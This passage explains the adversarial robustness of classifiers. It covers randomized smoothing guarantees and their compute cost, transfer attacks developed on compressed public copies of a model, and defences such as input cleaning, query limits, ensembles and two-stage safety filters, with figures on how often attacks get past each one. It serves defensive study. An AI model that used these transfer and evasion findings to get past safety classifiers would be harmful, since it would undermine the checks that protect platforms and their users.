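The guarantee works because a small shift in the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a shift of length *d* lowers the winning share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.16 could lower the share from 90% to 74%, and a shift of 0.32 could lower it to 50%.

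*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a second formula that can guarantee a larger radius when the losing votes are split among many classes. It replaces Φ⁻¹(*p*) with half the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's vote share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. With 60% of votes for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the radius rises from 0.06 to 0.19.

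A Euclidean distance of 0.32 is small for a picture. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 1.5/255 per value, well below the usual 8/255. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 0.2/255. The guarantee doesn't cover crops, new backgrounds or rewritten sentences, and it applies equally to wrong labels.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is only 93%, which gives a radius of 0.38. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius can reach 0.95.

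Classifying that many copies takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 copies per picture, and certifying 50,000 pictures took over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is at least 108 seconds per picture, so a platform certifying a million pictures a day would need at least 1,250 processors running constantly. The platform could use 100 copies per vote instead, but running a small model 100 times takes about as much computation as running a model 100 times its size once.

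Smoothing also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the classifier usually has to train on noisy inputs first, so adding smoothing to a finished model usually means retraining it. Pruning or quantising the model afterwards could weaken its certified robustness, and *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains networks to preserve it through both.

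### Practising on a small public model

Attackers can also create adversarial examples on a small public model and use them against a large private one. How often this works depends mostly on how similar the two models are.

Attacks found on a compressed copy of a model work almost as well on the original as direct attacks do. Rehman and Shafique measured this by dividing the accuracy lost to a transferred attack by the accuracy lost to a direct one. Attacks found on the 8-bit version were 99.7% as effective as direct attacks, and those found on the half-pruned version were 93% as effective. In their second design, the half-pruned figure was 90%. A company that publishes a compressed version of its private classifier therefore gives attackers a close substitute on which to develop attacks.

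Unrelated models share fewer weaknesses. *RaPA* (2025) measured targeted attacks on image models. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. Its method switches off random parameters of the practice model during the search, so that the attack relies less on that model's quirks. With one practice model, it succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 32.2% for an earlier method. With several practice models, it succeeded 63.3% of the time.

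It is unclear whether robust models are better for attackers to practise on. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares image models with and without adversarial training, and argues in its subtitle that robust models become better attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between a practice model's robustness and the success of attacks developed on it. But all ten models it compared had some defence, so it could easily have missed a difference between defended and undefended models.

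### Measures around the classifier

Cleaning the input is the easiest defense, but attackers can often plan for it. Saving a picture as a JPEG, for example, discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's pattern. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) found that attacks lowered accuracy more when the attacker included the compression in the search than when the same attacks were run on the raw pixels. This held even for five adversarially trained models, though the difference was smaller.

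Rejecting impossible inputs is more promising for tables of data, where genuine records should rarely fail the check. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) prepared attacks on a small neural network, sent them to other classifiers of network traffic, and filtered out the invalid ones. Filtering reduced the severity of the attacks by up to 52%, although one attack on one classifier became 9% more severe. However, in the earlier tests on loan applications, an attack that repaired each record as it went got past the same kind of check.

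Hiding a classifier's scores slows attackers down, but it gives little protection unless the company also limits queries. Lee and Chung tested one of their distilled students with two black-box attacks. The first used the scores and up to 5,000 queries per image, and cut accuracy from 83.7% to 58.6%. The second used only the label and up to 40,000 queries, and cut accuracy to 55.5%.

A query limit can catch honest users too. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless posts, a million people each write 20 posts a day, and the platform suspends anyone who has a set number of posts blocked in a day. If errors were random, a limit of three would suspend about 1,000 honest users a day, and a limit of five would suspend only one or two. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed about 3% of the time before reaching the lower limit and 5% before reaching the higher one.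 In practice errors aren't random, and someone who writes about the history of chemical weapons may be blocked every day.

Combining classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose an attack gets past each of two classifiers 40% of the time, and the platform blocks anything that either one flags. If their failures are independent, 16% of attacks get past both. If 63% of the attacks that fool one also fool the other, 25% get past both. Pairing a model with its own compressed copy would add almost no protection, since nearly every attack on one works on the other. False alarms also add up, so two classifiers that each block 1% of harmless posts could together block almost 2%.

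A company can also use a small model for the clear cases and send doubtful ones to a larger, stronger model, as the two-stage version of Anthropic's filters does. If the larger model costs 100 times as much to run and receives 5% of inputs, the two together cost 6% as much as running the larger model on every input.

But an attack that the small model confidently passes never reaches the large one. If 30% of attacks get through that way, the whole system misses at least 30%, however good the large model is. The company can set the small model to send more inputs to the large one, but if it sends 20% of them, the average compute per input rises from 6 units to 21.
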